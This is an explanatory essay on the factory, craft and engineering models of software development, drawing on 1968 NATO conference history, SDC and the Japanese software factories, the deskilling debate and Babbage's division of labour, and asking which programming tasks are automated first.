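# Software Factories, Software Craftsmanship and Which Programming Tasks Are Automated First

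## What are the factory, craft and engineering models of software work?

Since the late 1960s, people in the software industry have argued about how to organise the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. Three models recur. The factory model organises development as a repeatable process with standard tools, separate stages, measured output and quality checks. In the craft model, a skilled individual carries a piece of work from idea to finished code, and newcomers learn by apprenticeship. In the engineering model, trained engineers rely on codified knowledge, analysis and professional standards, and use their own judgement.

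The choice between the factory, craft and engineering models matters for automation because it affects which activities a company assigns to each person. A task is one activity, such as running a test. A role is a set of tasks within a team, such as tester, and a job is paid employment in a role. Displacement means that machines do work that people once did, whether or not anyone loses a job. The number of tasks a company automates doesn't determine how many jobs it cuts, since it can close a department after automating only a few tasks.

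### Two factory proposals from 1968

In *The Software Factory*, Cusumano (1992) credits R. W. Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, with the industry's first working definition of the term "software factory". Bemer wanted to reduce the variation in productivity between programmers. He proposed "a programming environment residing upon and controlled by a computer", and programmers would write, check and use their programs entirely inside it. The environment would supply compilers (which translate written code into machine instructions), simulators, documentation tools and a growing stock of test cases. It would also keep financial records so that managers could estimate the next project from the data of earlier ones. General Electric left the computer business in 1970, ending its commitment to commercial software.

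*Mass Produced Software Components* (McIlroy, 1969) starts from parts instead of tools. McIlroy worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where programmers wrote much the same supporting software afresh for each of about 100 general-purpose machines from a dozen manufacturers. He wanted a catalogue from which they could order a routine by precision, speed, size and robustness. In his example, the sine function, ten degrees of precision, two number formats, five ranges of input and three levels of error checking give 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 300 versions. McIlroy thought that a company would go broke writing 300 routines one at a time, and that much of the work would therefore be writing generators, which are programs that produce whichever version the customer asks for.

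His staffing plan is more useful than the catalogue for seeing whose work would be automated first. The pilot plant would need research-calibre people, and would otherwise look like a big software project "with the masses of coders removed". Fairly junior people would test the product by fitting routines to real machines, and managers would estimate how clear the product was by watching how easily the testers coped. One of the two earliest proposals for a software factory would therefore have removed the people who write routine code but kept the testers.

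The audience had doubts. A. d'Agapeyeff thought small off-the-shelf parts were hardly worth using, since a programmer with a good description could code one very quickly. A. G. Fraser was more sympathetic, but he had experience with a generator for file-management systems that could produce far more variants than anyone could test.

### The engineering ideal

McIlroy gave his talk at a conference that the NATO Science Committee sponsored in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. *Software Engineering*, the conference report edited by Naur and Randell (1969), explains that the study group behind the conference chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative. The phrase implied that software manufacture needed the kinds of theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that established branches of engineering already had. Meyer (2013), in *The origin of "software engineering"*, found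 the phrase in use more than two years earlier, although many accounts suggest that the group invented it.

D'Agapeyeff considered programming "still too much of an artistic endeavour". He wanted a more substantial basis that teachers could teach and managers could monitor. A participant named Harr showed what that might look like on a large project, the software for an electronic switching system. He listed thirteen steps from specification to final load test, and had staff design the tests for each block of the program in parallel with the coding. He also measured output, which was 515 words of program per person per year for the main operational program and 2,270 for one of the support tools. This fourfold difference presumably had as much to do with the programs as with the people.

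So far this resembles a factory, and some of those present did want one. But a factory keeps its knowledge in procedures and tools, so that an average worker can produce reliable results, while an engineer acquires it through training and uses it to decide matters that no procedure has foreseen. Several participants thought such decisions would keep arising throughout production. Peter Naur held that "there is no essential difference between design and production", because whoever writes the code still makes choices that affect how the system performs. He saw dividing the two as a practical convenience that worked only if the designers continued until the remaining choices no longer mattered to performance.

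Edsger Dijkstra went further and argued that a program's quality could not be established after it was built, because it depended on how the designers had structured the program. If he was right, a test department at the end of the production line can find faults but cannot add quality that the design lacks.

These people may not have spoken for programmers in general. Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, examined the list of participants and concluded that almost all leaned towards research and systems software such as operating systems. The managers who ran everyday business programming were absent. The report is therefore weak evidence of how most people worked in 1968, though it is good evidence of an ideal.

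### The craft reply

In *Software Craftsmanship* (2002), Pete McBreen borrowed the 1968 tactic of being deliberately provocative, but argued in the opposite direction. He complained that software engineering brings in a manufacturing metaphor and loses sight of the people who do the work. He accused it of trying to deskill development, or reorganise it so that less skilled and cheaper workers can do it. He proposed a small team of a master, journeymen and apprentices in place of the production line. His chapter *Journeymen Developers* describes the journeyman as a "skilled generalist" who can take on a project without help, and whose ability others can check by looking at the last application he or she built.

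McBreen's argument rests largely on project size. In *Understanding Software Engineering*, the book's first chapter, he uses the example of SAFEGUARD, an American missile-defence system whose software took 5,407 staff-years. Commercial applications, by contrast, seldom need more than 20 people and normally have to be running within 18 months. In the chapter *Hazards of the Software Engineering Metaphor*, he calls engineering excellent for some projects but inappropriate for most commercial ones. He also recognises that size limits craft, describing scaling engineering down to small problems as "just as hard as scaling up the craftsmanship approach" in a passage quoted in Igalia's *software craftsmanship a new imperative* (2009).

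The idea became a movement in 2009, when a group of developers published the Manifesto for Software Craftsmanship. It extends the Agile Manifesto, which put working software and collaboration ahead of documents and plans. Its goals are software that is well crafted as well as working, steady additions of value, a community of professionals and productive partnerships with customers. Its primary author, Bradbury (2014), recalls in *Five Years of Raising the Bar* a frustration with conferences where coaches outnumbered developers and people discussed software development without discussing code. He also reports that small teams of craftsmen routinely succeed where larger teams fail, but his firm sells this kind of work and he gives no count of successes and failures.

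Keogh (2011), a sympathiser, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Software Craftsmanship manifesto* that the wording seemed elitist because it casts developers who know they are still learning as the "others" whom the craftsmen are helping. The complaint points to a difficulty in the craft model, which depends on people being able to recognise a master.

| Model | What people standardise | Who holds the knowledge | How people judge quality |
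|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Tools, stages, documents and measurements | The organisation, in its tools, manuals and records of past projects | Defect counts and tests at fixed checkpoints |
| Engineering | Methods, theory and professional training | Trained engineers, drawing on a shared body of knowledge | Analysis and tests against a specification |
| Craft | Very little beyond shared good practice | The individual, who passes it on to apprentices | Reputation, past work and how well a program survives later releases |

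### One small change, three ways

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords. The program should send an email, confirm that the right person received it and accept a new password. Few real companies fit a single model as closely as the three invented ones below.

In the factory, an analyst writes the request on a standard form and hands it to a designer, who finds that the company's library already has one module for sending email and another for making single-use links. A programmer joins the two and submits a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must check before the team merges it. Continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every proposed change, runs the company's existing login tests. The change then goes to quality assurance (QA), the work of finding defects and deciding whether software is fit to release. A tester follows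 a checklist that covers an expired link, a link the customer has already used and a mistyped address. The last step is infrastructure work, which is setting up, updating and running the servers, build systems and networks that software depends on. Someone in that department installs the new version. Everyone logs hours and defects, and nobody has needed to understand the whole change. Cusumano describes a similar split between design, programming and testing at System Development Corporation, an American software contractor of the 1970s.

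The engineer begins with what could go wrong. If the email contains a six-digit code, there are a million possible codes, and an attacker who gets five guesses has one chance in 200,000. With unlimited guesses, the attacker will eventually get in. So the specification needs a limit on attempts and an expiry time for the code. It also needs a rule that the page gives the same answer whether or not an email address belongs to a customer. Otherwise a stranger could find out who shops there. A second engineer reviews this reasoning. Somebody else may well write the code, and the tests follow from the specification.

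In the craft shop, a journeyman takes the request and talks to the person who answers the shop's telephone. The journeyman learns that many locked-out customers no longer use the email address they signed up with, so the requested feature would not help them. The journeyman redesigns it, writes the code and tests together, gives the page layout to an apprentice and puts the result on the server. A week later, when the messages start landing in spam folders, the journeyman deals with that too. The master steps in only lightly. According to a review in the magazine developer.*, McBreen's master corrects the journeyman, who passes the lesson on to the apprentices, instead of working with them directly.

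All three shops test the change and install it, but those tasks make up different shares of people's roles. If a machine takes over running the login checklist, the factory's tester loses a large part of the role, while the journeyman loses a chore and may already have got rid of it. Bradbury says that people come to the craftsmanship community because they are committed to practices such as test-driven development, in which the programmer writes an automated test before writing the code that must pass it. Craftsmen have long automated their tests, and none of them describes this as the loss of a tester.

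Coding agents can be used under any of these models. They are AI systems that read code, use tools and make changes over many steps without a person directing each one. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes an arrangement close to the factory model, in which agents break up a feature request, write and test the pieces, and return pull requests for a person to inspect.

### The copying objection

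The factory comparison is difficult to apply to software. A car plant pays for itself by making the same design many thousands of times, but software has almost no such stage. Cusumano (1991), in *Shifting Economies*, calls replicating a finished program "a simple, almost instantaneous electronic process". People are left with design, in the broad sense of work whose result did not exist before. If every product is new, a production line would seem to have little to repeat. McBreen counts this in favour of craft, which, according to one of his section headings, "Works Because Software Is Easy to Copy", since one good small team can serve any number of users.

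The early advocates of the factory knew that software is trivial to copy. McIlroy called limitless replication "trivial for software" and said he wanted the techniques of mass production, by which he meant making many models of a part rather than many copies of one model. Kolence, another participant, called this "a mass design problem". Naur and Randell likewise defined production as making coded and checked programs for the first time.

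A fuller answer came from Cusumano (1987), in *The "Software Factory" Reconsidered*. Michael Cusumano, who studied manufacturing at MIT, argued that a firm can standardise how it develops software without standardising the software. He set out five strategies, by analogy with manufacturing:

- A job shop devises a new process for each product.
- A batch operation customises some of its processes and sells more than one of each product.
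- A rigid factory standardises both the process and the product.
- A flexible factory standardises the process and varies the product.
- A flexible manufacturing system also varies the product, and automates the process.

His model of the flexible factory was Toyota, which had learned to build cars efficiently in small lots. Such a plant saves money through economies of scope, in which different products share parts, tools and know-how. Economies of scale, in which each additional copy of one product costs less, contribute little.

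Cusumano then asked managers at 38 large software facilities in the United States and Japan about their tools and policies, using 23 criteria. Their answers spread across the whole spectrum. The facilities nearest the factory end were making customised or unique products, which the copying objection suggests is impossible. The survey seems to answer that objection by showing that factory-like management of design exists, but managers' own accounts cannot establish that it works better. Cusumano also chose kinds of software that need many people and much time, so his sample provides little evidence about the small commercial teams that McBreen had in mind.

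In the later paper, Cusumano adds the condition that factory methods suit software where the same problems recur from one project to the next. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who sorted work by how often exceptions arise and how easily people can analyse them. Where exceptions are rare and the problems are easy to analyse, an organisation can write the solution down as a procedure or build it into a tool, and then needs fewer highly skilled people. Craft work in Perrow's scheme also covers a limited range of problems, but they are ill-defined and hard to write down. A company will usually have both kinds of work, sometimes within a single role.

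### The claim about testing and infrastructure

A common claim is that automation displaces low-creativity QA and infrastructure work before the rest of software development. The claim is plausible because much of this work is repeated with every release, follows written steps and ends in a result that a machine can read, such as whether a test passes or a server starts. Automating it could also save money. In a breakdown of lifetime software costs that Cusumano described in 1987 as commonly cited, coding accounted for 7 per cent, testing for 15 and maintenance for as much as 70.

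QA and infrastructure are whole fields of work, and "low-creativity" describes only some of the tasks in them. A tester needs little creativity to go through the password checklist, but much more to think of a failure missing from it or to decide whether a known defect is bad enough to delay a release, and may do all of this in one morning. Infrastructure work likewise ranges from routine server updates to finding out why a payment system fails only at the end of the month. "First" is also ambiguous, because machines may take over a task long before anyone loses a job, or a company may cut the job because it expects machines to take over the task.

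Even among routine tasks, it is not obvious which will be automated first. McIlroy expected to do without coders but keep testers, and Fraser's generator could write more than anyone could check. If the cost of writing code falls faster than the cost of verifying it, demand for checking could rise while demand for coding drops. Programmers are also unreliable judges of which work is routine. After McIlroy's talk, A. J. Perlis joked that every specialist thinks "All parts of software but his are simple and easily parameterized". A fair test of the claim has to compare routine coding with routine testing and routine infrastructure work, because comparing routine testing with inventive design would show only that routine work is easier to automate.

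## What happened in the first software factories?

System Development Corporation (SDC), a contractor in Santa Monica, California, was the first American company to open a software factory. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, had set up SDC in the 1950s to write the software for SAGE, a computer system for air defence. By the early 1970s SDC was competing for fixed-price contracts, and it lost money whenever a project overran, as most did. According to Cusumano's *System Development Corporation* (1988), each SDC team chose its own tools and methods because the staff thought every project too unusual for a common policy.

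### SDC's production line

George Mueller, a former NASA manager, became chief executive in 1971 and started a research project on programming tools the following year. He later asked Jack Munson to turn the research into something profitable. Munson decided that tools were of little use until people agreed on a way of working, so he paused tool development. His team read the records of old projects, interviewed staff and wrote a manual of the practices that had worked best. The factory opened in December 1976 with about 200 programmers.

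A program office near the customer now decided what each system should do and drew up the overall design. It then sent specifications to Santa Monica, where one group did the detailed design, a second wrote the code and a third tested it. Each group had to hand over something finished, so managers could check progress at each handover. Harvey Bratman and Terry Court, who had led the research, estimated that coding and debugging made up only about 20 per cent of development costs, and complained that programmers had few good tools for the rest. They planned to automate writing documents and designing test data, and eventually the whole process, but some of the planned tools never appeared.

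The factory handled about 10 projects between 1976 and 1978, including systems for weather satellites and air defence. According to SDC's managers, all but one finished on time and within budget, with fewer defects than usual. These claims are hard to assess because SDC published no data from the projects, and the main source is Munson, who ran the factory. Ronald Atchley, who joined in 1977, told Cusumano that nobody was then keeping accurate statistics on productivity or quality.

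The exception was a communications system for the Los Angeles police. SDC's engineers did not know this kind of application, and specifying it took at least a year longer than planned. Factory programmers sat idle during the delay because few other projects were coming in. Program managers did not have to use the factory, and they preferred to build software with their own people instead of handing it a specification.

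Code reuse was disappointing too. At one point the factory was working on four systems for four different machines. The police system did use the same type of computer as an earlier project for transferring funds, so programmers searched the library for modules to reuse, but those they found needed recoding. "It was easier to do it than to go find it", Atchley recalled. SDC reused a lot of code only when both the machine and the application stayed the same.

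Mueller promoted Munson out of the factory in 1978, and new work soon stopped arriving. The programmers moved into the program offices, so that, as Atchley put it, "the factory workers go to the work". SDC was still using the manual in the late 1980s, and it drew on its factory experience when it wrote guidelines on buying software for the US Department of Defense. SDC kept the standard procedures but gave up the separation of roles, because a production line needs a steady supply of similar jobs and SDC's business depended on unusual ones. Automation played no part in the change.

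### Hitachi and Toshiba

Hitachi opened its Software Works in 1969, seven years before SDC's factory. It was short of skilled programmers, and customers were complaining about defects. Cusumano reports two early failures. A library of reusable components failed because nobody knew how to write a reusable module, and a single set of procedures did not suit both operating systems and customers' business programs. Managers then standardised how people designed programs, collected data on each activity and set standard times. They wanted to raise the average level of skill, and did not prescribe every step.

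In 1970 Hitachi's programmers finished over 72 per cent of projects late. The share fell to 6.9 per cent in 1974 and averaged about 12 per cent from 1975 to 1985. Hitachi counted a project as late if it reached the company's Quality Assurance Department after the due date, so the figure covers design, coding and the programmers' own testing, but not any delay after QA began its work. Managers could also lower it by scheduling more time at the start. Even so, automation can't explain the improvement, because nearly all of it came before Hitachi first invested heavily in computer-aided tools in the late 1970s.

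Toshiba's factory, which opened in 1977, made control software for power stations and other industrial plant. Projects generally took three years and were usually staffed by four or five systems analysts, 10 to 15 designers, and 70 to 80 programmers who wrote and debugged the code (Cusumano, 1991, *'Systematic' Versus 'Accidental' Reuse in Japanese Software Factories*). The products resembled one another, which made reuse much easier than at SDC, but Toshiba also had to push for it. Project managers accepted productivity targets they could meet only by reusing earlier work. Programmers had to deposit a set number of modules in a library each month, and the company gave awards for the ones that others used most.

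Toshiba's output rose from 1,390 lines per person per month in 1976 to over 3,100 in 1985. Toshiba counted all the code it delivered, including reused code, and converted it into the equivalent number of lines in assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions, so these figures don't show how many lines programmers typed. The 1985 figure corresponds to about 1,000 lines of Fortran, the language Toshiba used most. Reused code grew from 13 per cent of delivered lines in 1979 to 48 per cent in 1985.

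Combining the two series gives a rough estimate of how much new code each person produced. If the reused share was already 13 per cent in 1976, new code came to about 1,210 lines per person per month that year (87 per cent of 1,390) and about 1,630 in 1985 (52 per cent of 3,130). New code per person therefore rose by about 35 per cent, while delivered output per person rose by 125 per cent. Toshiba's own data also suggested that reuse was the main reason for its gains.

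Most of the displaced work was coding. One kind of reusable part was a design skeleton for a particular type of system, such as steel-mill control. A developer chose the right skeleton and filled in the blanks for the customer, and a code generator then wrote much of the program. EAGLE, Hitachi's comparable tool for business software, reduced routine testing as well as routine coding. Hitachi's engineers said it could produce 60 per cent of the application programs customers wanted from only 22 patterns, and it also generated and ran test commands. The company's internal audits found that productivity had risen 2.2-fold and that people spent much less time on testing and a larger share of their effort on design.

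The first software factories don't seem to have left programmers without work. Cusumano describes programmer shortages throughout, and the software for a typical power station grew from a few hundred thousand lines in the mid-1970s to two million by the early 1980s.

### More quality assurance

The factories built up QA as a role while tools were taking over some testing tasks. Before 1970 Fujitsu had no set procedures, and programmers tested their work as they saw fit. During the 1970s the company introduced formal inspection. After 1978 its QA department also began to study the development process to find the causes of defects.

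NEC spent years trying to set common standards for its several software sites around Tokyo. Its surveys suggested that differences in skill and experience affected individual performance more than anything else, so it put effort into training and quality circles (small groups of employees who look for ways to improve their own work). NEC also set up a central laboratory for development methods, but some of its researchers became too academic to be much help to the product divisions.

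All four Japanese companies reported large drops in defects. Each company measured defects differently, so the figures below show change within a company but cannot be used to rank the companies.

| Company | What it counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | Defects that users reported per month for each computer, as an index | 100 (1978) | 13 (1983–84) |
| Toshiba | Major faults that appeared after final testing, per 1,000 assembler-equivalent lines | 7 to 20 (around the factory's opening) | 0.05 to 0.2 (1985) |
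| NEC | Reported faults in transmission-control software, per 1,000 lines | 1.37 (before its quality programme) | 0.41 (by 1983) |
| Fujitsu | Defects in all the operating systems and similar software it supported, per 1,000 lines | 0.19 (1977) | 0.01 (1985) |

### Fujitsu and the vanishing division of labour

Fujitsu started its applications factory in 1977 with some of its most repetitive work. About 100 people converted existing programs to run on new Fujitsu computers. Managers considered this fairly straightforward, and the old program could serve as a test oracle, a source of correct results to test against. If the converted program gave a different answer from the original, someone had probably made a mistake.

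Conversion went well, so Fujitsu added 200 people and had them write new programs from specifications that systems engineers supplied. Until then, a single team had handled both the specification and the program. The new arrangement ran into the same trouble as SDC's, because many projects depended on close contact with the customer and on knowledge of unusual requirements. Some customers would not release confidential information unless Fujitsu's staff worked on their premises.

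The factory eventually handled about 75 per cent of Fujitsu's conversion work but only about 20 per cent of the new applications in its Systems Engineering Group. Most of the remaining jobs, around 800 small projects a year in the late 1980s, went to some three dozen subsidiaries and to subcontractors. This is probably the clearest evidence from the period of which software work suits a factory, although it shows where managers sent the work, not how much of it was automated. It is also relevant to the claim that testing and infrastructure are automated first, because conversion mostly involves changing code, and Fujitsu found it easier to standardise than anything else it tried.

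Better tools then undid the separation of design from programming. As Fujitsu improved its tools and built up its stock of reusable code, less-experienced programmers became able to build complete systems on their own. Cusumano writes that such projects then no longer needed the separation or more skilled engineers. Managers let the factory's staff do detailed design and eventually design whole systems. The systems engineers outside the factory spent more of their time on packages, where one design could serve many customers. For banks, Fujitsu had a menu-based tool that let people who knew little or nothing about programming produce large working programs.

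At Fujitsu, juniors with good tools took over some tasks that had belonged to experienced engineers. This is awkward for anyone who expects automation to start with the least skilled work. It is not obvious whether to call the change deskilling. A less skilled and presumably cheaper worker now did the job, which fits the definition, but the juniors' own role grew to include designing systems as well as coding from someone else's specification.

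### How did Japanese projects compare with American ones?

By the mid-1980s, American reports credited Japanese programmers with more than six times the output of American programmers and a tenth of the errors. These claims usually relied on a single company's numbers. In *A Quantitative Analysis of U.S. and Japanese Software-Engineering Practice and Performance*, Cusumano and Kemerer (1989) collected figures on 24 American and 16 Japanese projects. They asked managers to complete a standard form on staffing, tools, code and failures, and converted the size of every program into equivalent lines of Fortran.

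| Measure | United States | Japan | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on design (mean) | 31% | 39% | Yes |
| Effort spent on coding (mean) | 36% | 25% | Yes |
| Effort spent on testing (mean) | 33% | 36% | No |
| Reused share of delivered code (median) | 3% | 11% | No |
| Fortran-equivalent lines per work-year (median) | 2,943 | 4,663 | No |
| Serious failures per 1,000 lines in the first year (median) | 0.83 | 0.20 | No |

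The Japanese projects look better on productivity and failures, but the results varied so much within each country that chance could explain the gap. Managers also picked which projects to report, and Cusumano and Kemerer assume they probably chose their best. The failure data cover only 20 of the American projects and 11 of the Japanese ones.

A more basic problem with using these numbers to judge factories is that the study compares countries. Neither Toshiba nor NEC is listed as a participant. IBM is, on the American side, and Cusumano elsewhere counts it among the companies that worked in a factory-like way without using the name. So although the study rules out the wilder claims about Japanese superiority, it cannot show what a factory adds.

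The figures on effort are more useful here because two of those differences are significant. The Japanese teams spent a smaller share of their time on coding and a larger share on design, while testing took about a third of the effort in both countries. Full-time testers accounted for 86 per cent of the testing effort in Japanese projects, against 61 per cent in the United States. Shares can mislead, because testing's share rises when coding shrinks, even if the amount of testing stays the same. But if the Japanese projects were further along in industrialising their work, coding was the activity that had become a smaller part of it.

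Cusumano returned to the subject in *The Puzzle of Japanese Software*, a column in Communications of the ACM. His 2003 study with Kemerer and two others found a median of 0.02 customer-reported defects per 1,000 lines in 27 Japanese projects and 0.40 in 31 American ones. Yet Japan exported very little software apart from video games. He suggests that so few bugs may be a sign of an overly rigid style that discourages experiment, but admits that the cause is hard to establish. He also lists reasons for the low exports that are unrelated to factories, such as incompatible Japanese computers and corporate customers who preferred custom-built programs.

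### Were managers deskilling programmers?

Two American books, Philip Kraft's *Programmers and Managers* (1977) and Joan Greenbaum's *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979), interpreted methods like these as an attack on the people who used them. Kraft, a sociologist, and Greenbaum, a former programmer, had both interviewed programmers and their managers. Kraft argued that managers were breaking programming into simple pieces so that they could replace skilled, expensive workers with cheaper ones. He called structured programming the "centerpiece" of this effort. It requires programmers to build a program from a few standard patterns, such as repeating a step or choosing between two steps, so that others can follow it more easily. He made similar complaints about ready-made modules, which leave less new code to write, and about teams organised as a strict hierarchy under a chief programmer.

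The factories provide some of the best support for this thesis. Toshiba's stated policies included tools to raise the average programmer's performance, and Cusumano concludes that factory methods reduced reliance on highly skilled people, at least on similar projects. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) portrays programmers of the 1950s and 1960s as a threat to the corporate hierarchy because they had expertise that their supervisors lacked. American managers responded by looking for methods that would end their companies' dependence on the craft knowledge of individuals. Ensmenger and Aspray likewise see the "software crisis", the industry's name for its late and faulty projects, as a crisis of programming labour.

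Close control of programmers did not always go with low costs. SDC had supervised its programmers closely long before it had a factory. *An Institutional Analysis of the Formation of Jobs in Software Work* (Honarvar, 2015) quotes a SAGE participant who recalled that managers could restrict the data each programmer saw, decide when their program ran and "punish the person" who broke the rules. Yet each line of SAGE code cost far more than was normal at the time, and the project needed more programmers, not fewer. The military was paying, so the expense caused little concern. A commercial firm would have struggled to justify the same controls as a way to save on wages.

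Edsger Dijkstra, who had done much to develop structured programming, reviewed Kraft's book with open contempt in *A book review* (Dijkstra, 1978). He complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence. Kraft had written that managers routinely replaced older programmers with younger, cheaper ones. Dijkstra replied that no manager he had met would be that foolish, because competent programmers were so scarce.

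Dijkstra argued that much of the old work was clerical tedium, which people could mechanise because it was routine, while "the non-routine aspects of the programming task remained". Society had meanwhile found more ambitious uses for computers, so programming as a whole demanded more intellectual sophistication than before. In his view, older programmers without much formal training might be in trouble because the work had become more demanding, which was the opposite of Kraft's explanation. Dijkstra accepted that managers might divide up the work, but suggested that they did so to let less gifted people contribute too.

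Dijkstra's evidence was hardly better than Kraft's, since it was limited to the managers he happened to know. His account of routine work fits Fujitsu's conversion factory well, but it fits less well with what happened there later, when junior programmers took over design. Designing a business system had been skilled work, but it became easier once Fujitsu had built enough similar systems to store the solutions in a tool. Some parts of the work may always be hard, as Dijkstra said, but which parts are hard and who does them can change.

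Nearly three decades after Kraft's book, the columnist Robert Glass revisited the dispute in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, also in Communications of the ACM. He judged that most of Kraft and Greenbaum's predictions had been wrong. Object-oriented programming, which organises a program around bundles of data and the operations on them, had replaced structured programming as the leading idea, and nobody was calling it deskilling. Kraft had expected managers to bring maintenance under bureaucratic control, but they had not. Above all, building software was still too complex for deskilled labour.

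Glass conceded part of the case. He thought managers who promoted formal methods had wanted more control over programming, both then and later. His verdict also concerns the occupation as a whole. Kraft was wrong to predict that programming in general would become mass-production work, but a company that repeatedly builds the same kind of product can still reduce the skill its own projects need, as the Japanese factories did.

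### The coder and the compiler

An episode from before the factories tests the two positions, because machines took over a routine task almost completely. In the late 1940s the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided programming into planning and coding. A planner worked out the method and drew a flow diagram, and a coder translated each box of the diagram into machine instructions. Goldstine and von Neumann expected coding to become "a perfectly routine operation" for someone with moderate experience. They took this division of labor from the army's hand calculations, in which people with basic arithmetic followed printed sheets step by step.

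At ENIAC, an early electronic computer, the planners were typically male scientists and engineers, and the coders were women of low official status. Ensmenger shows that this separation did not last long. Coders often had to revisit the mathematics to finish the code. They had to understand both the problem and the hardware to find errors, and some scientists eventually left the whole job to them. Most companies later dropped the distinction and called everyone a programmer.

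In *The Myth of the Coder* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Bullynck and De Mol doubt that there was much of a distinction between coders and programmers to abandon. They accept that coding was a separate activity but found almost no evidence that it was a separate job. When asked at a 1954 MIT conference, only 8 of more than 50 participants said their groups distinguished coders from programmers. In 1959 the US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing. The list included a "coding clerk", who turned information from reports into codes for the machine to process, but nobody whose job was to translate flow diagrams into instructions.

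They trace the popularity of the coder to Grace Hopper, who led the work on automatic programming for the UNIVAC computer. Three articles by Hopper and her team in 1955 account for 60 per cent of the mentions of human coders that Bullynck and De Mol found in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper was promoting "automatic coding", an early form of the compiler. Many people doubted that it could compete with a good programmer, so it helped her case to name the worker it would replace. She described the coder's function as "the first human operation to be replaced by the computer itself", but admitted that nobody had ever clearly distinguished a coder from a programmer.

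Compilers did take over the translation. According to Ensmenger, the developers of Fortran and COBOL, the leading programming languages of the late 1950s and 1960s, originally intended to eliminate the need for skilled programmers. Instead, the languages raised programmers' status by freeing them from tedious detail and giving them more time for analysis and design. The industry analyst Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that at least half the hours in a programming project went on analysing and defining the problem, work that no improvement in languages would shorten. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers, and observers thought it needed 50,000 more immediately.

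On this evidence, Dijkstra was right about what would happen to routine work. But programmers had two advantages that other workers may lack. Computers were becoming cheaper and far more powerful, so demand for software grew faster than compilers could reduce the labour needed to write it. Most programmers also planned as well as coded, so automation removed only part of their job. Bullynck and De Mol compare Hopper's campaign with recent promises that AI models will make programmers obsolete, and expect programming practice to absorb the new tools just as gradually. The parallel is limited because a compiler only translates decisions that a programmer has already made, whereas a coding agent makes many of them itself.

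We can also learn little from the compiler about what automation does to people whose whole job is one routine task, because so few companies had created that job. Hopper hoped that automatic coding might free coders to become programmers, but most of the people it affected were already programmers. In a company that had split the work as Goldstine and von Neumann proposed, the coders would have needed retraining or another job.

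## Why does dividing work into stages make tasks easier to automate?

Economists connected the division of labour with machinery long before anyone wrote software. Adam Smith, in *Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave three reasons why people produce more when each does only part of the work. They become more dexterous, they lose less time switching between jobs, and they benefit from machines that let one person do the work of many. Smith thought ordinary workers had invented many of these machines, since someone who repeats one simple operation all day naturally looks for an easier way to do it.

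Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, considered this explanation incomplete. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he added that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill each part requires. Someone who makes a whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest operation, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easiest one.

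His example was an English pin factory, where ten people spent about 7.7 hours in total making a pound of pins, and their labour cost 12.9 pence. The man who coated the pins with tin earned 72 pence a day, and the women who attached the heads earned 15. If the tinner had made the whole pound himself in the same 7.7 hours, the labour would have cost about 46 pence, or 3.6 times as much.

Dividing the work isolates simple operations that a machine might perform, but it also gives them to the lowest-paid people, so a machine that replaces them saves less money. An hour of fixing heads costs nearly five times as much when the tinner does it. In software, an hour spent running a test checklist likewise costs more when a senior developer does it than when a junior tester does. The craft shop therefore saves more money for each hour of checklist work it automates, although the factory usually has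 many more of those hours.

Babbage also described an American machine that drew the wire, cut it, ground the point and began to form the head. It mostly followed the order of the hand process but made the head differently. People coiled a thinner wire, cut off two turns and hammered them onto the pin, whereas the machine squeezed the end of the pin into a hollow. Nobody had to mechanise the coiling and cutting of the thinner wire, because the new method made them unnecessary. Karl Marx copied Babbage's definition of a machine as a union of simple tools into his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* and stressed that the division of labour had created those simple tools.

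### De Prony's mathematical tables

Babbage argued that dividing mental work brought the same savings, citing a French project of the 1790s. The government had asked Gaspard de Prony for a huge set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. De Prony worked out that he would not live to finish them, even with three or four able helpers. Then he happened to open Smith's book in a bookshop, read about pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

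Five or six leading mathematicians chose formulas that many people could work on at once. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into numbers. They passed these to 60 to 80 others, who completed the tables using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

The method of differences made this possible. The square numbers are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. Anyone who knows the first square (1), the first gap (3) and the amount by which the gaps grow (2) can therefore continue the table by addition alone. The gap after 3 is 3 + 2 = 5, so the square after 4 is 4 + 5 = 9.

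The method also makes the results easy to check. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, every later square will be wrong too. A supervisor who multiplies 7 by 7 and finds 49 in the right place has checked all the additions up to that point, unless two mistakes cancel out. De Prony's middle group could verify the results without redoing the work, and he also had two workshops do the same calculations separately and compare them.

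Babbage designed his calculating engine to replace the entire large group. By 1833 he had assembled about a ninth of it, but he never completed the rest. He expected mathematicians to turn to finding better ways of preparing problems for the machine. In this case, dividing the work was only part of what made it suitable for a machine. Splitting the tables among 80 people would not have helped if every share had still needed a mathematician. The experts first had to redesign the calculation so that most of it consisted of one simple, checkable operation.

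### The task model

Economists today usually analyse automation with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied this model to computers in 2003. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly were routine, but driving a truck was not, because drivers cannot fully explain how they do it.

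This definition of "routine" reflected how people programmed computers at the time. A programmer had to write out each step, so a routine task was not necessarily easy or dull. Dividing work helped because instructions written for another person are often close to the rules a machine needs. Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* traces the same idea to Taylorism, the management method in which managers measure everything and separate thinking from doing. Once managers have written instructions for workers, programmers can work from the same text.

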